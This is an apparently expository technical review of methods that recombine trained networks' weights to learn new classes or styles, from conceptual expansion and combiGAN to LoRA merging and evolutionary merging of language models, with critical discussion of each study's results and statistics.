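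The search is short because it stops after ten failures. If one random change in a hundred would help, ten attempts would find a helpful one about 10% of the time, and ten separate searches of ten attempts each would find at least one about 63% of the time. Guzdial and Riedl ran the search ten times in each experiment and kept the network with the highest accuracy on the training pictures. The test pictures played no part in that choice, so it doesn't inflate the test results as picking the best test score would. Still, a single run would probably do worse than the reported figures, and Guzdial and Riedl describe no similar selection for the methods they compared with theirs. All ten runs together took much less time than the original training of CifarNet.

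### Foxes and plains

The main experiment added an eleventh class to the ten in CIFAR-10. In one version the new class was foxes, which look a lot like the cats and dogs already in CIFAR-10. In the other it was plains (grassy fields), which resemble none of the ten classes. The pictures of foxes and plains came from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. Guzdial and Riedl used 100, 50, 10, 5 or 1 pictures of the new class, and made five random selections for each number. They tested every network on 100 other pictures of the new class and 10,000 pictures of the original ten.

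Guzdial and Riedl compared conceptual expansion with three other methods. The first was ordinary training of CifarNet on the old and new pictures together. The second, transfer, kept the early layers of the trained network and retrained the layers that decide between classes. The third, which needed no further training, averaged the trained network's outputs over the new pictures and used that average as a template for the new class. The table gives the average accuracy they report for each method, in per cent. The last column shows the range of accuracy on the ten old classes.

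| New class and method | 100 pictures | 50 | 10 | 5 | 1 | Old classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foxes: conceptual expansion | 34.0 | 26.0 | 28.3 | 23.0 | 12.0 | 79–82 |
| Foxes: ordinary training | 7.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 62–76 |
| Foxes: transfer | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 87–88 |
| Foxes: average outputs | 11.0 | 11.0 | 9.6 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 83–86 |
| Plains: conceptual expansion | 53.0 | 45.7 | 31.3 | 28.3 | 23.0 | 82–84 |
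| Plains: ordinary training | 50.0 | 42.0 | 16.0 | 0 | 0 | 62–63 |
| Plains: transfer | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 87 |
| Plains: average outputs | 23.0 | 23.6 | 22.0 | 18.6 | 15.6 | 83–86 |

The fox results are more convincing. With five or more pictures, conceptual expansion recognised at least twice as many foxes as any other method, and the gap was usually much larger than the variation between selections. Guzdial and Riedl think the other methods could not learn to separate foxes from cats and dogs with so few pictures, while conceptual expansion could build features to do this from existing ones.

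For plains, the advantage over ordinary training was only three or four points with 50 and 100 pictures, less than the variation between selections of pictures. With ten pictures, the average was 31.3% with a standard deviation of 22 points, so the outcome depended heavily on which ten the network got. An earlier version of the paper reported a single result of 71% for ten pictures, which now looks like a lucky selection.

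Some of the zeros probably reflect how the comparison was set up more than how well the methods work. The published version describes ordinary training as using 10,000 of the old pictures. If ten of 10,010 training pictures are foxes, a network can get every fox wrong and still have an error rate of only 0.1%, so training does little to make it learn the class. A common remedy is to count each fox picture many times, and a baseline that did this might have been harder to beat. Ordinary training also reached only about 62% accuracy on the old classes in most of these tests, although CifarNet normally reaches 85%, so it seems to have been a weak baseline.

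Conceptual expansion lost a few points on the old classes, nearly always because the network applied the new label too widely. In the 71% result, the network recognised 71 of the 100 plains, but it also labelled 189 airplanes, 46 deer and a few pictures from other classes as plains. Fewer than one in four of the pictures it labelled as plains were really plains, partly because the test contained 1,000 pictures of each old class and only 100 of plains. With equal numbers, up to three quarters of its "plain" labels could have been right. But in practice a rare class usually makes up few of the pictures a classifier is given, so the lower figure is perhaps more realistic.

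Increasing the number of fox pictures from ten to a hundred raised accuracy by only six points, and fifty pictures gave a slightly worse result than ten. Guzdial and Riedl take this as a sign that the method depends less on training data. A weak search would also produce this pattern, because a short series of random changes can't make much use of the extra information in more pictures.

With all 500 available pictures, ordinary training reached 83% on plains and conceptual expansion only about 50%. Guzdial and Riedl conclude that their method suits only problems with little data. However, the earlier version of the paper reports that the ordinary network scored 62.5% on the old classes, against 80.8% for conceptual expansion. It also reports that conceptual expansion was still far ahead on foxes with 500 pictures, at 54% against 5%.

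### A hundred classes, and the pegasus

Guzdial and Riedl also expanded the ten-class network to all hundred classes of CIFAR-100, with ten pictures of each. They worked out starting filters for each class separately, as if it were the only addition. Conceptual expansion reached an average accuracy of 11.13%, compared with 6.43% for transfer, 4.10% for average outputs and 1.20% for ordinary training. CifarNet reaches only about 30% on this task when trained on all 50,000 pictures, so conceptual expansion achieved more than a third of that accuracy with a fiftieth of the data.

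Conceptual expansion clearly did best, but the ten original classes were useful to the other methods too. Guessing among a hundred classes is right 1% of the time. Transfer did more than six times as well as that, and average outputs about four times as well. The paper's claim that only conceptual expansion beat chance is therefore mistaken.

They collected fifteen photo-realistic pictures of a pegasus from Flickr. In one test, the network recognised four of five pictures. In another, which used five pictures to guide the search and ten for testing, it recognised five of the ten. Accuracy on the old classes was 80% in the first test and 82% in the second.

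The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 28% to 99% for four out of five, and about 19% to 81% for five out of ten. Guzdial and Riedl also don't report which old pictures the network mistook for pegasi. If many of them were horses, the network may have learned little more than to label some horses as pegasi. A better test would include many pictures of ordinary horses, as well as pictures of horses with birds nearby.

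### A better search: CENAS

Guzdial and Riedl had called the greedy search only a starting point. Singamsetti, Mahajan and Guzdial (2021), in *Conceptual Expansion Neural Architecture Search (CENAS)*, replaced it with an evolutionary search that can also change the network's architecture. They report that greedy search has trouble moving away from the starting filters. It settles on a local optimum, a network that no single change improves, although much better networks exist further away. In the pegasus example, a good solution might require one change that makes the network misclassify horses as pegasi and a second that corrects the mistake. Greedy search rejects the first change, so it never reaches the second.

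CENAS keeps ten networks at a time. In each of 100 generations, it makes new networks by joining the first part of one to the last part of another, applies random mutations, scores the results and keeps the best ten. A network can therefore survive for a while without being the best. Four of the seven mutations change the architecture by adding or deleting a convolutional layer, or by adding or deleting pattern detectors within a layer. The other three change the conceptual expansion by multiplying a filter by a random number between −2 and 2, replacing an f, or adding another f with its own filter.

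The score is the average of the accuracies on each class, so a class with ten pictures counts as much as a class with 5,000. A network that always answered with the new class would score only 10% on a ten-class problem, whereas it would score 100% if only the new class were tested.

To test CENAS with few pictures, Singamsetti and colleagues trained CifarNet on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, then added the tenth using between 10 and 500 pictures. They repeated this with different classes held out, and used no gradient training after the CENAS search. They mainly compared CENAS with an architecture search that copied weights from earlier networks and then trained them in the ordinary way. With fewer than 100 pictures, the other methods' accuracy on the new class fell almost to zero, while CENAS stayed above the 10% expected from guessing, even with ten pictures. CENAS was also better at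 recognising the new class with 100 to 400 pictures. From about 400 upwards, the architecture search that copied weights did as well or better.

Accuracy on the new class did not rise steadily with the number of pictures. Singamsetti and colleagues suspect that variety matters more, and that ten pictures showing a class from many sides may help more than fifty similar ones. The large variation in the plains experiment fits this idea. But they tested only one selection of pictures for each number, always taking the first ones in the training set, so we can't tell from their results whether the differences came from variety or chance.

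They also tested CENAS with plenty of data, by moving a network from one collection of pictures to another with similar classes. They trained the final networks in the ordinary way for another 30 passes through the data. CENAS beat the other architecture searches on three of four tasks and took about 7 hours of computing time, while the other searches took more than 50. But a plain CifarNet, trained from scratch on the new collection, beat CENAS on three of the four tasks. It scored 96.4% against 89.9% on one set of handwritten digits, and the other two differences were less than a point. Recombining old weights seems to offer little when there is enough data to train on.

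The same tests show roughly how much the greedy search lowered accuracy. A greedy version of CENAS scored 74.9% on one photograph task, compared with 77.7% for the evolutionary version, and 81.7% compared with 82.5% on the other. On digits the two were practically equal. The better search therefore added less than three points, although the ordinary training at the end may have hidden part of the difference. A random walk, which accepted every change, ended near 11% on both photograph tasks, about what guessing would give.

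### Later versions and later methods

*Combinets v2* (Banerjee, 2021) replaced the random changes in conceptual expansion's search with stochastic gradient descent, the standard form of gradient training, and reported much higher accuracy than the original. However, Singamsetti and colleagues found that CENAS did better than this version when pictures were scarce. Using gradients also makes the method less distinctive, since the original changed a network without training it.

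Guzdial's group later used Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play board games. In *Transfer Learning for Underrepresented Music Generation* (Doosti and Guzdial, 2023), the original network is the root of a tree, and every other node is a different combination of its weights, with similar combinations close together. Unlike greedy search, this method can return to an earlier node when a branch produces no improvement. Doosti and Guzdial kept the search close to the root because a network that moves too far may lose useful features. They used the method to adapt a music generator to Iranian folk songs. Mahajan and Guzdial had earlier used it to predict people's financial health.

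Large pre-trained models have since removed much of the need for conceptual expansion in image recognition. CLIP compares a picture with any written label, so a user can add a class by typing its name. Where a name isn't enough, users commonly run a few example pictures through a large pre-trained network, average the resulting features, and compare new pictures with that average. This is close to the average-output method that conceptual expansion beat in 2018, but it describes a fox with hundreds of features learned from millions of pictures instead of scores for ten classes such as "truck" and "frog". Conceptual expansion would have to beat this newer version to be useful for photographs today. It has a better chance where the pre-trained model's training data included little like the new material, which is why Doosti and Guzdial chose Iranian folk music.

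## Adding a new kind of output to a generative model

Recombining the weights of image generators can produce pictures that none of the original generators would make, such as a photorealistic face with a cartoon character's proportions. The most convincing results take one aspect of the picture from each original generator. Building a generator for a new class, which Guzdial and Riedl attempted with foxes, is harder.

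They worked with generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN has two parts. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into a picture, and the discriminator D outputs the probability that a picture x is real, meaning that it came from the training set. Training alternates between them. It adjusts D to separate real pictures from generated ones, then adjusts G so that D gives its pictures higher probabilities. In symbols, with E for an average over many pictures, the training looks for

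min over G, max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

This process does not reward images of an unfamiliar class. If a generator trained on horses and birds produced a pegasus, a good discriminator would rate the picture as fake, because no training picture looks like it, and the next adjustment to the generator would make such pictures rarer. Pinkney and Adler (2020), in *Resolution Dependent GAN Interpolation for Controllable Image Synthesis Between Domains*, call GANs "inherently unable" to generate images from a truly novel domain. Generating such images requires changing the weights by a method other than this training.

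### Foxes from five other generators

Guzdial and Riedl started with five DCGANs, an early type of GAN for images. They had trained each on a large collection of one kind of picture: birds, cats, dogs, aircraft or cars. The new class was foxes, for which they used 500, 100, 50 or 10 pictures from CIFAR-100.

Their method, nicknamed combiGAN, first runs the five discriminators on the fox pictures and measures the proportion that each one classifies as real. As with the classifier, these proportions set the starting filters. The greedy search then adjusts the filters to produce a combined discriminator for foxes. A second search combines the five generators, using the combined discriminator to score each candidate's pictures.

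For comparison, Guzdial and Riedl trained a DCGAN on the foxes alone (ordinary training) and retrained the dog DCGAN on the foxes (transfer). They also tried two variants of combiGAN, each using the discriminator from one of these two networks to score the candidates. For each network, the table gives the inception score (higher is meant to be better) and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from real foxes (lower is better), both based on 10,000 generated pictures.

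| Method | 500 pictures | 100 | 50 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| combiGAN | 3.83 / 0.33 | 4.23 / 0.10 | 4.05 / 0.22 | 4.67 / 0.44 |
| combiGAN, discriminator from ordinary training | 4.61 / 0.28 | 4.38 / 0.29 | 4.03 / 0.12 | 4.79 / 0.13 |
| combiGAN, discriminator from transfer | 3.05 / 0.31 | 4.40 / 0.43 | 1.69 / 2.36 | 3.06 / 1.20 |
| Ordinary training | 2.98 / 0.33 | 1.76 / 0.33 | 1.06 / 10.8 | 1.20 / 10.8 |
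| Transfer | 3.38 / 1.05 | 3.26 / 0.36 | 3.97 / 0.21 | 4.40 / 0.11 |

Ordinary training failed with 50 or fewer pictures of foxes, while combiGAN still produced something. CombiGAN and transfer were much closer. On KL divergence, combiGAN did better than transfer with 500 and 100 pictures, about the same with 50 (0.22 against 0.21) and clearly worse with 10 (0.44 against 0.11). The combiGAN variant that used the discriminator from ordinary training came close to transfer with 10 pictures, at 0.13, and beat it with 50. CombiGAN had a higher inception score than transfer with every number of pictures, but with 50 and 10 the lead was smaller than the reported variation.

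Neither measure is good at showing whether a picture looks like a fox. The inception score uses a classifier trained on ImageNet, and it is high when the classifier labels each picture with confidence and gives different pictures different labels. The lowest possible score is 1, so the 1.06 for ordinary training with 50 foxes means the classifier gave nearly the same output for all the pictures. A perfect fox generator would score low on variety because it would draw only foxes, so a generator that drew a mixture of dogs, cats and cars could outscore it. Guzdial and Riedl use the score only to compare how much the pictures look like objects of some kind.

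The KL divergence is more relevant. A classifier that had learned foxes from 500 pictures labels the real foxes and the generated pictures, and the divergence compares how often each label occurs:

KL = sum over labels of p log(p/q)

Here p is a label's share among real foxes and q is its share among generated pictures. The divergence is zero when the shares match. In the earlier version of the paper, conceptual expansion also produced this classifier, which recognised only 54% of test foxes. A generator therefore scores well partly by reproducing the classifier's mistakes. Suppose the classifier labels half of real foxes "fox" and half "dog". If it labels 25% of a generator's pictures "fox" and 75% "dog", the divergence is just 0.14, about the same as the best results in the table.

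The pictures give another reason for doubt. Guzdial and Riedl published the picture from each network that the classifier was most confident was a fox. CombiGAN's pictures tended to keep something like a face even when it was trained on very few foxes, while those from transfer tended towards "fuzzy blobs". Yet transfer had the lowest divergence of all with 10 foxes. Its divergence was also almost ten times as high with 500 foxes as with 10, which is hard to explain except by noise or a flaw in the measure. At 32 by 32 pixels, even a real fox is little more than an orange shape with ears, so we can't tell from these pictures whether a network learned to draw foxes or only to draw blurred dogs in the right colour.

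### Iranian folk melodies from a pop-music model

Doosti and Guzdial applied the tree-search version of conceptual expansion to MusicVAE, a music generator from Google's Magenta project. MusicVAE is a variational autoencoder, in which one half compresses a short melody into a list of numbers and the other half rebuilds the melody from the list. Feeding random lists into the second half produces new melodies. MusicVAE had been trained on about 1.5 million music files collected from the web, probably mostly popular songs.

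The researchers tested how accurately MusicVAE rebuilt ten songs from each of four genres, to find one it handled badly. It got 95.8% of the notes right for synth pop, 87.9% for horror film scores, 84.4% for video game music and 43.8% for Iranian folk. They then collected 100 Iranian folk songs and split them five different ways into 80 for adapting the model and 20 for testing it. The search scored candidate models by their accuracy on the 80 songs. The reported result is the average for the best three models it found.

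| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Training from scratch on the folk songs | 34.3% |
| MusicVAE unchanged | 76.2% |
| Fine-tuning all layers | 55.0% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 78.8% |
| Conceptual expansion with tree search | 84.0% |

Fine-tuning all the layers made the model worse, probably because training on 80 songs destroyed useful features. Conceptual expansion did best, and Doosti and Guzdial conclude that combinations of features from Western popular music can approximate those of Iranian folk music.

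The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. The unmodified MusicVAE scored 76.2% on the larger collection, so the 43.8% score used to single out the genre may depend heavily on the choice of ten songs. Nearly all of the method's lead over last-layer fine-tuning came from two of the five splits, where it led by about 18 and 10 points. The two methods were almost level in two other splits, and fine-tuning won in the fifth. Of the 20 test accuracies for the baselines, 19 are multiples of 1/32. A two-bar melody in MusicVAE has 32 steps, so each figure may come from a single melody.

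Doosti and Guzdial acknowledge that rebuilding a melody is also a different task from inventing one. Doosti, who has expertise in Iranian music, listened to newly generated melodies. Those from conceptual expansion and from last-layer fine-tuning both sounded closer to Iranian folk than the original model's, with a narrower range of pitches and more repeated notes. But this was one person's judgement, and it didn't favour conceptual expansion over fine-tuning.

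### Swapping layers by resolution

Conceptual expansion searches for a useful combination without information about what any weight does. Users of StyleGAN, a family of GANs from Nvidia, could often choose the combination by hand because its layers have fairly clear roles. The early layers work on a coarse grid of 4 by 4 points and set features such as the pose and shape of the head. Later layers work on finer grids, up to 1,024 by 1,024, and control lighting and texture.

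Pinkney and Adler started with a StyleGAN trained on photographs of faces and fine-tuned a copy on about 5,000 faces from ukiyo-e, a style of Japanese print. They then built a third network by taking each layer from one model or the other, according to its resolution r:

θ_new = (1 − α) θ_photo + α θ_print, with α = 1 if r ≤ r_swap and α = 0 otherwise

With r_swap at 16, the layers up to 16 by 16 resolution come from the print model and the finer ones from the photograph model. The combined model generates a face that has the structure of a ukiyo-e portrait but looks like a photograph. Swapping the two models' layers gives a face with natural proportions that looks like a print.

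The same method, used with about 300 cartoon faces, produced photo-realistic people with large eyes and small chins. Given the same random numbers, the original and mixed networks produce faces that look broadly like the same person. A user can therefore turn a real photograph into a cartoon by finding the numbers that reproduce it in the original network and feeding them to the mixed one. Neither training set contained realistic photographs of people with cartoon proportions, so this kind of picture is new, although its structure and texture each come from one of the networks that were combined.

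Pinkney and Adler report no measurements, but they show 24 unselected pictures from each mixed network, which is better evidence than a few chosen successes. Layer swapping works less well when the two kinds of picture are very different. *StyleAlign* (2021) explains that fine-tuning on a very different kind of picture changes the layers much more, so layers from the two models no longer fit together. For a gradual transition between such kinds of picture, it recommends blending all the weights by a single coefficient instead.

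### Merging generators without their training data

Layer swapping needs two models that share a base model. Avrahami, Lischinski and Fried, in *GAN Cocktail*, asked what to do with GANs that different people trained separately and released without the training pictures. Averaging the weights of two such generators gave images with no recognisable structure, as one would expect if their units are in unrelated orders. (Guzdial and Riedl describe no step to line up their five DCGANs either, so perhaps their search succeeded only where it kept most of one parent.)

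*GAN Cocktail* first gives the models a common ancestor. One generator, say for cats, becomes the root, and a copy of it trains on pictures made by the dog generator until it produces dogs. The average distance between layers of the cat model and this "rooted" dog model is 232, compared with 419 for the original dog model. Averaging the cat model and the rooted dog model gives images that recognisably mix the two animals.

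Avrahami and colleagues treat these hybrids, the only new kind of animal in the process, as a halfway stage. They wanted one network that draws either a cat or a dog on request, so they trained the averaged network further on pictures from both original generators. They measured the result by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures as an image classifier represents them, with lower scores being better. The cat and dog network scored 20.8, against 21.9 for the best alternative and 17.7 for a network trained on the real photographs.

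The finished network can still make some new pictures, because both animals now use the same internal description. Combining a dog's coarse features with a cat's fine ones gives an animal with the dog's pose and shape, including its ears, and the cat's appearance. Avrahami and colleagues used human faces alone to find a change that turned heads from side to side, and in a network merged from human faces and cats, it turned the cats' heads too.

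Merging works less well when there are more parents or they are less alike. The FID for cats was 22.1 after merging with dogs and 27.8 after merging with cars. It rose to 30.2 when one network of the same size generated cats, dogs, cars and human faces.

### Putting a particular subject in a particular style

Most work on combining image generators now uses diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove some of it at each step, guided by a written description. A user can teach such a model to draw their own dog by training a LoRA adapter on four or five photographs. A second adapter can learn a painting style, sometimes from a single picture. Merging the two should let the model draw that dog in that style, which neither adapter learned to do.

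The simplest merge adds the two adapters' weight changes, each multiplied by its own coefficient. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) notes that this is often good enough. But *ZipLoRA* (Shah, Ruiz and colleagues, 2023) found that it often distorts the subject or loses the style, and that finding good coefficients by trial and error takes a long time. It traced the problem to columns of the two weight changes that point in similar directions. Suppose the subject adapter has a column (1, 0) and the style adapter has (0.8, 0.6). Their sum is (1.8, 0.6), so the change in the subject's direction is 1.8 instead of 1. If the style column were (0, 1), the sum would be (1, 1), which keeps both adapters' contributions intact.

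ZipLoRA therefore gives every column its own coefficient, with m_c holding those for the subject (the "content") and m_s those for the style. A short run of gradient training sets the coefficients while the weights stay fixed. It minimises

(change in subject pictures) + (change in style pictures) + λ Σ |m_c · m_s|

The first two terms keep the merged model close to what each adapter does alone. The last term, summed over layers, falls when a column with a large coefficient in one adapter has a small one in the other, so the adapters mostly use different columns. Each adapter can work without some of its columns because most of its contents are redundant. Shah and colleagues set the smallest 90% of an adapter's values to zero without visibly harming its pictures.

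In a 45-person study, participants preferred ZipLoRA to simple addition 83% of the time and to a model trained on the subject and style together 71% of the time. On an automatic measure of likeness to the subject, ZipLoRA scored 0.42, addition 0.36 and joint training 0.38, while likeness to the style was about the same for all three. Joint training beat merging in Zhou and Rodolà's experiment, but it doesn't always do so. Here it had trouble learning which features belonged to the subject and which to the style, whereas separate adapters already keep the two apart.

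Merging can't separate features that an adapter has already learned together. One style adapter had learned from a watercolour of a cliff, and the merged model put a cliff in the background of every picture.

Later methods mostly try to control more precisely where each adapter acts. *K-LoRA* (2025) uses only one adapter at each attention layer, chosen by comparing the sums of their largest weights. It favours the subject in the early steps and the style in the later ones, because diffusion models settle a picture's layout before its surface. *Expanding the Content-Style Frontier* (2025) also changes the balance over time, but blends the adapters instead of choosing between them. *QR-LoRA* (2025) addresses the problem during training, by keeping the adapters' changes perpendicular so that simple addition works. *OrthoFuse* (2026) merges adapters that multiply the base weights by rotations,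 instead of LoRA adapters. It points out that K-LoRA tends to choose the adapter with larger weights, which makes it sensitive to differences in scale.

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Training-Free Fusion of Subject and Style LoRAs*, choose between adapters by their effect instead of their size. At each layer, their method runs both adapters and keeps the output that differs more from the base model's. This is closer to routing than to merging, because the choice can change with every prompt and step. The method also adjusts the picture at each step towards reference images of the subject and the style. People choosing among four methods preferred its pictures 53% of the time, compared with 22% for the runner-up.

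Its automatic scores are less persuasive, because the nudging directly raises the kinds of similarity the test measures. In a separate test, choosing layers without nudging raised one measure of likeness to the subject from 40.1% to 43.7%, while likeness to the style fell slightly, from 60.3% to 59.5%. The comparison also makes ZipLoRA's advantage less certain. Cao and colleagues found that it captured style better than simple addition (60.4% against 48.9%) but kept the subject less well (35.7% against 43.0%), the reverse of what Shah and colleagues reported. Both teams took their subjects and styles from the same two collections, but each tested only about 30 pairs, so rankings of these methods may depend on the pairs chosen.

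A failed picture typically keeps the subject but loses the style or shows it unevenly. Cao and colleagues show a K-LoRA picture of a cat whose head and body are in different styles, and another picture where an oil-painting style has disappeared.

Two subjects are much harder to combine than a subject and a style. Xia (2026), in *MORE*, reports that loading two subject adapters into FLUX, a widely used diffusion model, keeps both subjects in fewer than 4% of images. In the rest, one subject disappears, the two fuse, or the image splits into a collage. A style can apply to the whole picture, but two subjects need separate places in it, and adding the adapters' weights doesn't assign those places. Xia's method merges a pool of adapters once, in a form that keeps each subject's part separable. For the first 30% of the generation steps, it restricts each part to its own region of the picture.

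### New faces from 65,000 models

Blending subjects is a failure when the user wants both of them, but it is useful for inventing a new one. *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024) does this on a large scale with a method called weights2weights. The team behind it fine-tuned about 65,000 copies of a diffusion model, each on pictures of a different face. Every copy had a very small LoRA adapter of about 100,000 numbers. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the adapters vary most. A new adapter is a point in the space of those directions:

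θ_new = θ_mean + β₁w₁ + β₂w₂ + … + β_m w_m

The w's are the directions. To create a new person, one draws each β at random from a bell curve that matches the original adapters' mean and spread in that direction. Each w is a weighted sum of the original adapters' differences from their mean, so the new adapter is in effect a merge of the 65,000 original adapters with random coefficients.

The resulting model draws the same invented person repeatedly in different scenes. To check for copying, the team compared invented people with the closest of the original models. They looked like different people, although they often shared features such as the jawline or eye shape. The team judged only a few examples by eye, but the check suggests that the method recombines features instead of reproducing whole faces. However, the base model could already draw faces, and drawing a new member of a known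 class is much easier than the task Guzdial and Riedl set with foxes.

The same space helps when there is only one photograph of a real person. Ordinary adapter training on a single picture overfitted to it and scored 0.43 for likeness. Searching for the best β's scored 0.64, close to the 0.69 for ordinary training on several pictures. The search took 55 seconds instead of 220. Restricting it to combinations of existing faces evidently rules out most bad solutions. Given a cartoon or a painting, the search returns a realistic person with similar features.

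That restriction is also the main weakness. If a person has features that were rare among the original 65,000, the search returns the nearest face it can build, which may not look like them. Because all the identities occupy the same space, adding two of these adapters gives one person with blended features instead of two people. Adding an adapter for Pixar's animation style worked, because its weight changes were nearly perpendicular to that space.

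## Searching for blending coefficients in language models

Searching for good coefficients can turn a useless merge into one that beats all its parents. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known example, an experiment at Sakana AI in Tokyo that merged one Japanese model with two English maths models. The merge found by search solved 52% of a set of maths problems in Japanese, while the best parent solved 30% and a merge made with a standard recipe and no search solved 4%. Later searches use more elaborate methods, often for smaller gains, and a search with few examples can easily find coefficients that only seem good.

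### TIES and DARE

The Sakana AI search adjusted the settings of TIES and DARE, two methods for reducing interference that alter the task vectors before adding them to the base model.

TIES works in three steps. It first trims each task vector, keeping the largest changes and setting the rest to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes and takes the sign of the total. Finally, it averages the changes that have this sign and ignores those with the opposite sign. In this invented example, three parent models each have four changed weights, and trimming keeps the two largest changes in each model.

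| Weight | Parent A | Parent B | Parent C | Plain average | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.20 | −0.12 | +0.10 | +0.06 | +0.15 |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.16 | +0.01 | +0.05 | +0.16 |
| 3 | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.30 | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| 4 | +0.01 | −0.02 | +0.01 | 0 | 0 |

On weight 1, the increases from parents A and C outweigh parent B's decrease, so TIES averages only the increases and gets 0.15. In a plain average, the changes partly cancel and the result is only 0.06. The disadvantage of TIES is that it discards the opposing change entirely, as it does with parent A's increase on weight 3.

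DARE randomly sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p and divides the surviving entries by 1 − p. With p = 0.75, a change of 0.02 has a 75% chance of becoming 0 and a 25% chance of becoming 0.08, so its average is still 0.02. Each unit in a large network adds up thousands of weighted inputs, so the random errors largely cancel. If two parents are treated this way, both keep a change to the same weight only one time in 16, so their changes interfere less often. DARE tends to harm models that have had very long fine-tuning, probably because their larger changes produce larger errors.

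DARE-TIES drops changes at random, as in DARE, and then chooses signs as in TIES. Each parent then has two settings: its coefficient and its density, which is the share of its changes that are kept (1 − p).

### The search loop

Three parents have six such settings between them, and trying ten values of each would take a million merges. Akiba and colleagues used CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), a general search method that repeats four steps:

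1. Draw a batch of candidate settings z at random from a bell-shaped cloud, z ~ N(m, σ²C). Here m is the centre of the cloud, σ is its overall size and C is a matrix that describes its shape.
2. Build the merge for each candidate and score it on the search set.
3. Move the centre m to a weighted average of the best candidates, typically the better half of the batch.
4. Adjust σ and C so that the next batch spreads further in directions where good candidates lay.

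Suppose a parent benefits from a high density only when its coefficient is also high. The good candidates then lie along a diagonal. C stretches the cloud along that diagonal, so the search wastes fewer merges on other combinations.

CMA-ES requires only a score for each candidate, so it can directly optimize a measure such as the share of correct answers. It also avoids the extra memory that gradient training requires. Scoring the candidates takes most of the compute. The Sakana AI search tested 1,000 merges on 1,069 problems each, which required generating more than a million solutions. Crisostomi identifies this repeated scoring as the main reason evolutionary merging has been impractical on consumer hardware.

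### Maths problems in Japanese

All three parents came from the same base model, Mistral-7B, which has 7 billion weights. Shisa Gamma had been trained on Japanese, while WizardMath and Abel had been trained to solve maths problems in English. The test used 250 school maths problems from GSM8k, a common English benchmark, translated into Japanese. For the search, Akiba and colleagues translated the other 1,069 problems in GSM8k's test portion. They avoided its training portion because the maths models had already been trained on it, so their scores there were unreliable. An answer counted as correct only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

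| Model | Maths in Japanese (%) | General Japanese (average score) |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma (Japanese) | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath (English maths) | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel (English maths) | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| TIES, no search | 4.4 | 63.7 |
| DARE-TIES, no search | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| Best fine-tuned parent | 43.2 | 55.9 |
| DARE-TIES with search | 52.0 | 70.5 |

The maths parents are much better at maths than these scores suggest. WizardMath solves 83.2% of the GSM8k problems in English, but here answers reasoned in English counted as failures. The merge combines maths from two parents with Japanese from the third, but it still solved far fewer problems than WizardMath does in English.

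A score from 250 problems has a margin of error of about six points either way. The merge leads its parents and the unsearched merges by well over that, but its lead over fine-tuning is only just large enough to be convincing. The fine-tuning used the same 1,069 problems and tried several learning rates on each parent, both with LoRA adapters and by updating all the weights.

The merge also scored higher on general Japanese than any of its parents. That score is an average over nine tasks, and the one maths task accounts for about half of the 4.4-point gain over Shisa Gamma. Most of the rest came from two question-answering tasks, while the score on judging whether one sentence follows from another fell by six points.

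The two unsearched merges used default settings from a popular guide to merging. These defaults are unreliable. When the same team merged Shisa Gamma with LLaVA to answer Japanese questions about pictures, default TIES raised LLaVA's score from 14.3 to 16.0 and default DARE-TIES lowered it to 9.4, although DARE-TIES had done better than TIES in maths. The searched merge scored 19.7.

For the maths merge, the search found three similar coefficients that added up to nearly 2, so the merge amplified the parents' changes instead of averaging them. Shisa Gamma kept the largest share of its changes. Akiba and colleagues suggest that its long training, on 100 billion tokens of Japanese, made its changes hard to thin out without damage. They also tried separate settings for different groups of layers but saw no notable improvement, which they attribute to the limited search data.

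To see how much the choice of parents matters, the team added models that had nothing to do with Japanese or maths, such as a Spanish model and a biomedical one. A slightly modified version of the search reached 50.0% with no irrelevant parents, 46.8% with one or two, 48.4% with four, and 40.8% with eight. The smaller differences could easily be due to chance. An ideal search would have given the irrelevant models coefficients near zero and lost nothing, so the drop with eight probably occurred because 22 settings are harder to search than six.

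The method also worked on larger models. Merging a Japanese parent that scored 13.2% with a maths parent that scored 8.0% gave a model that scored 31.2%. The same paper describes a search for ways to chain whole layers from different parents, which brought a smaller gain in maths when used alone.

### Model Swarms

Few people have a thousand suitable examples for a new task. LoraHub, a 2023 method, had already searched for the coefficients of LoRA adapters using only a handful of examples. *Model Swarms* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 200 examples for most tasks and a different search method, particle swarm optimization.

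Each "particle" in the swarm is a full set of adapter weights. Feng and colleagues trained ten adapters for the language model Gemma-7B, each on a different kind of instruction data, and added ten random blends of pairs to make a swarm of 20. A particle has a position x, which is its weights, and a velocity v, which is the direction of its next move. In each round, every particle updates both:

v ← (1/S) [r₁φ₁v + r₂φ₂(p − x) + r₃φ₃(g − x) − r₄φ₄(w − x)]

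x ← x + λv

Here p is the best position this particle has found, and g and w are the best and worst positions any particle has found. A particle keeps some of its current direction, moves towards p and g, and moves away from w. The φ's set the strength of these four influences, and the r's are random numbers between 0 and 1, redrawn each time. S is the sum of the four products rφ. The step length λ shrinks by 5% per round. A particle that has not improved for five rounds goes back to its own best position. The search ends after 50 rounds, or earlier if g has not improved for ten rounds, and the result is the model at g.

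Although the formula moves millions of weights at once, the swarm can only reach blends of its starting adapters. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Model Merging to Evolution* that every particle remains a weighted sum of the starting adapters, with coefficients that add up to 1, though some may be negative. With ten starting adapters, the swarm in effect searches for nine free coefficients.

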